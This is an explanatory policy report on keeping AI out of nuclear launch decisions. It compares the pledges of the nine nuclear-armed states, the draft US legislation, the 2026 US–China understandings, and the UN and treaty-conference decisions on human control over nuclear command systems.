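A weapon that travels for a long time before attacking a port would fall outside the Geneva convention if it carried a nuclear warhead. Even with a conventional warhead, it could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if people had chosen the port. Ireland has raised a concern about weapons that travel for a long time, but the current text does not clearly resolve it.

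A rule on nuclear launch would allow Russia to use its Poseidon torpedo as long as a person ordered the attack. It is less clear whether Russia could send one to sea with instructions to attack if it lost contact with Moscow. The rule should cover this case, because software would determine when the conditions for nuclear use had been met. But Russia could reply that its leaders had made the decision before the torpedo left port, which raises the same problem of pre-delegation as Perimeter.

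A ban on all uncrewed vehicles with nuclear warheads would be unacceptable to any nuclear-armed state, since it would cover every ballistic missile. States that wanted to eliminate Poseidon would need a narrower ban on this type of weapon, perhaps as part of a wider arms-control treaty.

**A missile-defence interceptor.** An incoming missile may leave a crew only minutes or seconds to react, so armies have good reasons to automate interceptors. An interceptor that chooses among incoming missiles would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. The United States wanted the definition to specify engagement "with lethal force", which could have excluded interceptors that can destroy only other missiles. But many interceptors can also hit aircraft with people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft,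 killing three airmen.

An interceptor that counted as an autonomous weapon could still be legal. The proposed rules would require testing and human control, and even the ICRC's stricter limit would allow attacks on missiles, because missiles are military by nature. If the crew chose which particular missiles to destroy, the interceptor might not count as an autonomous weapon.

A rule on nuclear launch would not affect interceptors with conventional warheads, but the interceptors that defend Moscow reportedly carry nuclear ones. If they were fired automatically, a machine would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, though for defense. A rule covering all "nuclear use" would prohibit this, but a rule about attacking another country might not. Russia would probably want an exemption because these interceptors would have very little time to work.

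**Drones that hunt nuclear forces.** Mobile launchers help protect some of a country's missiles because an enemy cannot easily find them all. A conventional drone that searched a forest and attacked any launcher it found would clearly be an autonomous weapon. It would still be legal under the elements the experts have discussed if it complied with humanitarian law.

The ICRC's proposed limits could even steer armies towards such targets. Its working paper lists missiles and military radars among the objects that autonomous weapons could still attack. This makes sense for protecting civilians from misdirected attacks, but launchers and early-warning radars are among the worst targets for nuclear stability. Kimball's warning about AI that tracks a rival's nuclear forces also covers loitering autonomous weapons, which wait over an area for a target to appear.

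The danger extends to wars involving countries without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that AI could help these countries disrupt an adversary's nuclear systems, and that some nuclear-armed states already include such threats in their doctrines. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to hit a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. A treaty binding only the nine nuclear-armed states would not have applied to Ukraine.

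Neither a ban on automated launch decisions nor a ban on AI inside a state's own NC3 would cover these drones. The Rome participants also demanded that states prevent AI-assisted attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure, which could cover a drone strike on a command post or a warning radar. It is less clear whether this would protect a mobile launcher, which is a weapon rather than part of the command network. The most reliable solution would be a promise not to attack either type of target with autonomous weapons, but a country at war with a nuclear-armed state might be unwilling to give up that option.

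Some targets would be hard to classify even then. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy might destroy a communications centre to stop conventional air strikes, and the government under attack might think the enemy was trying to disable its nuclear forces. That government would not care much whether a pilot or a machine had chosen the target.

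### Would a nuclear rule be easier to negotiate?

In its narrowest form, a nuclear rule should be easier to accept than a broader ban on autonomous weapons, because it would require nine governments to give up something none of them is known to want. Many armies already want more autonomy in drones and other conventional weapons. The African group in Geneva supported prohibitions but also wanted to protect the lawful development of technology for defence. Russia argued that autonomous weapons have major advantages for complying with humanitarian law.

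Bangladesh told the experts that arms control "is rarely an act of goodwill. It is a calculation of security." On that view, a government would give up little by promising that a person will always order a nuclear strike. It would benefit whatever other countries did, because its own software would be less likely to start a war by mistake. Much of the remaining benefit would depend on its rivals, since a single automatic launch system could endanger every other country.

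The case against this view is that nuclear command is much more secret than most conventional weapons. A government might fear that explaining how it would retaliate could help an enemy prevent the retaliation. States also describe nuclear command differently. Su and colleagues report that in China NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision-making and awareness of events. Two governments could therefore accept a ban on "AI in NC3" and expect it to cover different things.

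The diplomats in Geneva also have a head start of more than a decade, but their progress is only partly useful for nuclear launch because they spent much of their time on questions such as how to recognise a lawful target.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to the wider proposals than to the narrow rule. Governments could promise to keep a person in charge of the launch order without revealing much about their networks, though others would have little way to check. To limit AI in warning systems or in preparing options, governments would have to agree on which functions to restrict and probably explain more about how those functions work. That could be harder than negotiating rules for many kinds of drone.

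Putting both subjects into one treaty would probably make agreement harder still. In the Geneva talks, any nuclear-armed party could use the consensus rule to block the whole text to protect its arsenal. France and Pakistan, which now support negotiations on conventional autonomous weapons, would have a reason to join the opponents.

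## What have the nuclear-armed states promised so far?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have made no known pledge. None of the promises is a treaty obligation. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people involved in the steps that inform a leader's decision and carry it out, while China and India have made a clear promise only about the decision itself.

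A state can occasionally bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because French leaders had shown that they meant to be bound. No government has indicated that it means to be bound by its promises about AI and nuclear weapons, which appear in policy papers, conference documents, speeches and meeting summaries.

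### The United States

The American pledge began in mid-2021, when Chris McGuire, then working at the White House, proposed that the government promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recently recommended a similar statement. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. In his account, the promise got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

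The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, requires a person to stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That sentence does not specify which actions count as critical.

In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the promise, in slightly different words, in its national report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but the report dropped the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" those tasks. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence. Read literally, however, the 2022 version requires a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process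 could satisfy the 2026 version. Both versions are executive policy, so a president can change them without asking Congress.

Congress stated its own position in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. It is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the passage quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Congress mentioned the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

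This is a weak form of law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives the section's title as "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence". Congress normally uses "sense of Congress" for opinions that create no enforceable duty. The text is somewhat firmer than the title because it declares a national policy, but "should not" is much weaker than a prohibition.

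Advocacy groups have interpreted the section in different ways. The Center for AI Policy said it directs that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", although the passage it quotes does not contain that phrase. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, which helped develop the section, says the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode's reading fits the text better, because Congress required human action in carrying out the President's decision but did not require a person to check the information behind that decision. The 2022 review goes further than the law on this point.

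The defence act for fiscal year 2026 does not appear to have changed this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes new rules on the security of military AI, a ban on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek and other Chinese systems, and a steering committee on advanced AI. The report does not mention decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it covers only selected provisions of the act.

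Congress is now considering a legal ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would forbid the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a wider ban a few days before the committee finished its draft, which would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. The nuclear ban is an exception in a draft that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomous weapons.

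If Congress passed this clause, the narrowest part of American policy would become binding domestic law, and a president could no longer drop it alone. The promise about "informing" the President would remain only policy. But on 14 July a motion to begin debating the bill in the Senate failed for other reasons. It won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, and Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, whose summary mentions an AI incident-reporting programme but no ban on automated launch decisions. The two chambers would have to agree on a single text before sending it to the President.

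### Britain and France

Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase openly allows for AI in those systems. The word "political" suggests that the government was thinking mainly of the prime minister's authority over a launch. Britain also encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments.

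Two months later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This is the broadest wording that any nuclear-armed state has adopted for itself. But a working paper does not become part of the treaty, and the other parties do not have to approve it.

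Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms-control official, recalls that the United States was the first of the P5 to make such a promise, and that Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022. But the British strategy and the joint paper both came out before the American review. His account could still fit those dates if American officials had drafted and shared the wording of their promise before publishing it.

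France's position rests mainly on the joint paper. France's national report to the 2026 review conference refers to the 2022 commitment under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

In 2024 all three governments also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", a political declaration from a summit in South Korea on the responsible use of military AI. The Blueprint repeats the formula from the joint paper almost word for word and calls it "especially crucial". According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan is the only other nuclear-armed state that endorsed the Blueprint.

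### China and the sentence from Lima

The United States spent about two years trying to get a similar promise from China. On 2 May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, said publicly that the United States would welcome the same statement from China and Russia. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, did not think he was accusing either country of automating its launch system. They believed China already agreed with the principle, because its UN ambassador had said in March that "relevant weapon systems" must always be under human control. But one of them, Jeremy Chan, expected China to hesitate to make an explicit nuclear pledge while the United States refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

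Other talks gave little reason for optimism. American and Chinese officials briefly resumed nuclear arms talks in November 2023, but these stalled. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during a summit of Pacific countries. The White House announced afterwards that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that a Chinese government summary made the same point. The two leaders did not sign a joint document.

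McGuire considers even this statement unusual, because China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy. Vaddi calls the sentence "much simpler, less expansive" than the American pledge. The three Western states promised human involvement in informing the decision and in executing it, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. If software declared an attack without any officer looking at the data, and a country's leader then personally ordered retaliation, the leader would have kept to the Lima sentence. But an American president who allowed this would have broken the 2022 pledge, because a warning of attack is surely critical to informing the decision.

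A narrow sentence was probably easier for Beijing to accept, since it revealed nothing about Chinese warning systems or command procedures. It also led to little, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association wrote that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice.

China made a more general statement in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, saying that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This could cover the missiles as well as the order to use them. It is less likely to cover early warning or advice to leaders, since a radar or a planning program is not a weapon system. The quoted passage does not define "relevant".

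### The AI incident channel of September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the Washington summit in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Both governments announced this, and China's Foreign Ministry included it in a list of eight points of consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

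CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither the memorandum nor the AI safety channel limits what a state may do with AI. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The incident channel could still matter for nuclear weapons. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a warning network, a quick message might persuade the other government that it was not under deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. But the experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to handle other problems, such as an AI-driven cyberattack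 that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.

The US-China AI dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks.

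### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Trump's officials call AI "SI", for superintelligence. Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

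The first of these sentences covers any military decision that AI makes, while the others cover only major ones. The understanding presumably includes a nuclear strike, which would be a major military action on any reasonable reading. It would also extend the principle to large conventional operations, which Biden and Xi had not mentioned in their sentence on human control. But requiring that a human be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control, because an officer who starts a system and watches it work is involved.

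The Chinese account is much more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the idea as something Xi told Trump rather than something they had agreed. Rediff (2026) printed the American and Chinese versions side by side, and they differ in the same way.

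The 2026 understanding has no joint text, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* states that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024 two governments each published the same sentence, but for 2026 the public has only one minister's description in a television interview and a Chinese summary that is compatible with it but does not confirm it.

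On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would hold back American companies. He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A week later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

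Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also noted that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, which would increase that pressure.

### The declaration with Putin

The same day, Trump and Xi held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, the first between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The meeting produced a joint declaration, which the Trump–Xi understanding had not. All three governments published the declaration in nearly identical wording. The main difference, according to Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, was the order in which they listed the countries and leaders.

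None of the declaration's four points mentions AI. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), a Greek report that translates the full text, notes the omission. The leaders called for reform of the United Nations, promised to increase supplies of refined fuel, and said that the International Criminal Court should not abuse its jurisdiction. On nuclear weapons, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and the American and Soviet governments jointly adopted in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

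The three governments could raise AI in that dialogue but have not said they will. They also set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin acknowledged at his press conference that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

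### Russia

Russia has said less about machines and nuclear launch than the other four members of the P5, and it has avoided the wording they use. Its clearest statement is in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In an unofficial machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia says it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders.

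"The field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from early warning to firing. But in this sentence Russia only describes what it says it already does. It does not promise to continue or name any action that needs a person. "Decisive role" is also hard to apply to Perimeter, the retaliation system in which leaders may approve retaliation before an attack and a small crew may carry it out afterwards. Russia could say that people played the decisive role by giving that approval, whatever happened later.

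An earlier Russian comment helps to explain the vague wording. In December 2024, responding to a UN resolution on military AI, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said a human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed including terms that other governments would use in a treaty, such as "meaningful human control", in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

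### India and Pakistan

In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, addressed the UN General Assembly's First Committee. He said India accepted that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", and endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reported.

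Misri's sentence is stronger than Tewari's because it says what "will" happen and covers decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, which might include raising alert levels or moving warheads. Tewari described a principle and limited it to the use of nuclear weapons, much as Biden and Xi had done. Neither official committed India to keeping people involved in early warning or in preparing options. In the same October speech, India said it was ready to turn its policy of not using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement, but the report does not indicate that it made the same offer on AI.

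Pakistan's stated position is broader, but it is more an endorsement of other countries' promises than a promise about its own arsenal. In its reply to the UN resolution on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". "Nuclear-weapon states" is also the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for the P5, which would exclude Pakistan if its diplomats meant it in that sense.

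Pakistan accepted the wider formula on informing and executing nuclear decisions when it endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. It is the only nuclear-armed state outside the P5 known to have done so. The Blueprint is not binding, and Pakistan has not publicly explained how it applies the formula to its own forces.

### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea is known to have promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's list of national statements, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for either country, though the association could have missed a statement in Hebrew or Korean.

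Israel's silence fits its much older policy of never officially confirming that it has nuclear weapons. A pledge about who may launch them would come close to an admission, but Israel could support a general principle for all states without mentioning its own forces.

A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and requires them to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire, which would be a form of pre-delegation. There is no public evidence that a machine would make the decision. Still, North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose published law appears to conflict with the principle the others have endorsed, at least if that principle requires a person to decide at the time of the attack.

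### The nine states compared

The table's last column covers warning, assessment and the preparation of options, the steps that inform a leader before the decision. None of the pledges is binding under international law.

| State | Pledge and key wording | Form and date | Does it cover steps before the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the President's decisions | Nuclear Posture Review and joint paper, 2022; national report, 2026 | Yes. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act is less explicit |
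| United Kingdom | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | National strategy and joint paper, 2022 | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | The same wording as the United Kingdom | Joint paper, 2022; cited again in 2026 | Yes |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching US and Chinese summaries, 2024; white paper on weapons systems, 2025 | No |
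| Russia | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report, 2026 | Unclear |
| India | Humans should take "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statements at UN disarmament meetings, 2026 | No clear commitment |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Reply to a UN resolution; Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes, but only through the Blueprint |
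| Israel | None known | None | No |
| North Korea | None known; a 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation | None | No |

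## What have the United Nations and the nuclear treaty conferences decided?

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the nuclear powers' separate pledges into a common rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state appears to have voted in favour. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty called for human control on 4 December 2026, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. None of these decisions binds a state that has nuclear weapons.

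### The text of resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23 (2025) was the UN General Assembly's first attempt to deal with the dangers of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Ten more states joined later, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in Kiribati.

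The resolution has four operative paragraphs, which are the ones that ask for action. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those with AI. "Demands" is a strong verb, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. The demand covers all of these systems, whereas Biden and Xi had mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. It also covers systems without AI, so a government could not escape it by building an automatic trigger from simple if-then rules. But the Assembly did not define "control and oversight", and an officer who watches a warning system and can switch it off arguably provides both.

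Paragraph 2 is more specific but covers only NC3 systems that include AI. In it, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies confirming that these systems remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A rule-based trigger without AI would therefore violate only the general demand in paragraph 1.

The phrase "initiate decisions" is also ambiguous. The sponsors probably meant that software must not start a nuclear strike on its own, but the literal wording could also cover a warning system that detects missiles and automatically summons a president to an emergency conference, since that starts the decision process. A treaty would need to distinguish between the two cases.

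The Assembly also asked that the governments' policies "operationalize" human control, that is, explain how it works in practice. This may be the hardest request to satisfy. The United States, Britain and France have published statements of principle, but none has publicly listed the actions that require a person. The Assembly asked governments to report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can decline to give details and still comply.

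It is also unclear which states should publish a policy under paragraph 2. If "nuclear-weapon states" means only the P5, that paragraph does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the demand in paragraph 1 applies to every arsenal.

In paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses an urgent need for "common understandings, confidence-building measures and other appropriate measures", and asks UN disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties to develop them. The resolution does not mention a treaty on AI. The nearest reference is in the preamble, which recalls a 1978 UN document on preventing nuclear war "where possible through international agreement". Paragraph 4 put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session and was the only paragraph to take effect without further action by governments.

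In the rest of the preamble, the sponsors said they feared that AI could shorten the time leaders have to respond and distort the information they receive, especially before a launch decision. They also listed technical weaknesses such as hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact), malfunctions and hacking. But they encouraged research on using AI to verify disarmament.

The sponsors quoted the sentence that the United States and China had endorsed in 2024, along with the broader commitment by Britain and France, to show that the principle was already familiar. None of the four governments voted for the resolution.

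### How states voted

The First Committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The plenary, where all UN members vote again, adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

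Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China therefore abstained, and so did India and Pakistan if they mean all nine nuclear-armed states. The table compares these votes with the plenary vote on resolution 80/58, which covers military AI in general.

| State | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI (80/58) |
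|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | In favour or absent |
| France | Against | In favour or absent |
| China | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| India | Probably abstained | In favour or absent |
| Pakistan | Probably abstained | In favour or absent |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |

Britain and France stand out because they opposed only the resolution about nuclear weapons. Their 2022 commitment to human control is at least as detailed as the Assembly's demand, so their votes are not good evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. Governments can reject a resolution because of its other paragraphs or who would oversee the rule. The votes do show that Britain and France were unwilling to let the Assembly demand a promise of human control, though they had made one themselves.

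The opponents also tried to test support for individual passages. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records that the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. In the plenary, the paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses passed 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the decision to return to the subject in 2026 passed 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Both paragraphs received fewer yes votes than the whole resolution, mainly because fewer states voted on them, so neither seems to have been especially controversial.

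Other plenary votes from the same session help to explain the division.

| Subject of the resolution | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| The nuclear ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |

Resolution 80/23 won almost as many votes as the two older nuclear texts, and far fewer than the one on military AI. This suggests that many governments treated it as a vote about nuclear weapons more than about AI. But only nine states opposed it, while 45 opposed the ban treaty. Many American allies that vote against the ban treaty probably abstained here. They would be the obvious governments for Mexico to approach if it wanted a larger majority.

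*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk. It names rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons as the main limits.

Past experience gives little reason to expect the nuclear-armed states to follow an Assembly resolution they did not support. India has sponsored a resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998, according to News India Times, and wants states to take weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets in peacetime. The Assembly has adopted the resolution year after year, yet the United States still keeps the option of launching on warning.

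The resolution is also unlikely to create a legal duty through custom. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that called the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It found that they did not establish a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, and its opponents control most of the world's nuclear weapons.

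### The 2026 session

It is unclear whether Mexico and its partners introduced a second resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in autumn 2026. The agenda item allowed but did not require one, and sponsors of UN resolutions sometimes wait two years before proposing a new text. If they did not introduce one, resolution 80/23 remains the General Assembly's position.

Delegates did discuss the subject in October. India made its statement on nuclear decisions, and the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over military AI. Pakistan warned that armies were already using AI to identify targets, as PressAfrik reported in *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". A month later Trump and Xi reached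 their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, outside the UN.

Russia also put forward a draft favouring a legally binding cybersecurity treaty based on national sovereignty. France objected that Russia's own conduct was incompatible with the principles it was promoting. The draft is relevant because hacking is one of the main threats to NC3 networks, although it did not address AI in nuclear command. Russia opposes binding rules on military AI, but the draft shows that this opposition does not extend to every new technology.

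On 27 October the First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The opponents included China, Russia and North Korea, while the United States and France abstained, Jiji Press (2026) reported. The resolution refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that failed five months earlier and calls on nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" on disarmament talks.

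### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. Their 2026 conference in New York was the first since the UN General Assembly asked meetings of treaty parties to develop common understandings on human control. It was also a rare chance to propose wording on this to all five recognised nuclear-weapon states in a forum they value.

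The parties adopt a final document by consensus, and they failed to agree on one in 2015 and 2022. During the 2026 conference, Ray Acheson wrote in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) that it had so far reflected rising tensions and conflicts elsewhere, as expected. The conference ended in May without consensus, the third failure in a row.

No public account makes clear what the conference's drafts contained about AI. Governments can reuse any such wording in later talks, but they cannot treat it as agreed, because the parties did not adopt a final document.

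The conference still prompted some governments to state their positions. The American, French and Russian reports discussed earlier were all submitted to it. These reports were easier to produce than an agreed sentence because they didn't need anyone else's approval. But each government could also choose its own wording, so the P5 finished the conference with different promises and no common definition.

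Even a successful conference would have left out the four nuclear-armed states outside the P5. When a consensus conference fails over one dispute, even paragraphs that no one opposed can be lost, so the failure does not show that the P5 disagree about human control. This is a practical reason to negotiate a rule on AI separately, though a separate forum would lack the treaty's near-universal membership.

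### The nuclear ban treaty conference

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans the states that join it from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its 75 parties held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers. Together they made up almost 150 of the UN's 193 members, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times.

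In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could increase the risks of nuclear weapons. They called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control. The mention of early warning makes it harder to read the appeal as covering only the final launch order. But the reported wording does not specify what control should involve at each step or include a call for a separate treaty on AI.

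The parties made this call even though they want to abolish nuclear weapons and some abolitionists fear that a human-control rule could make the weapons seem acceptable. In the same declaration, they said it was "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately, and they criticised the modernisation of nuclear arsenals.

The declaration doesn't change the parties' forces, since none of them has nuclear weapons. Its influence depends on the nine nuclear-armed governments, which stayed away. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had affected them anyway. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had just expanded its law on compensation for test victims.

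The timing makes some influence plausible but does not establish it, because both countries had faced pressure from victims for decades. Compensation is also a much smaller concession than accepting outside rules on nuclear command. The conference's most concrete decision was to create a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 test explosions with offers of help, but the parties postponed the creation of an international trust fund.

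### Military AI in general

Resolution 80/58 on military AI passed much more easily than the nuclear text. The Assembly adopted it on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The Netherlands and South Korea led the effort, as they had in 2024.

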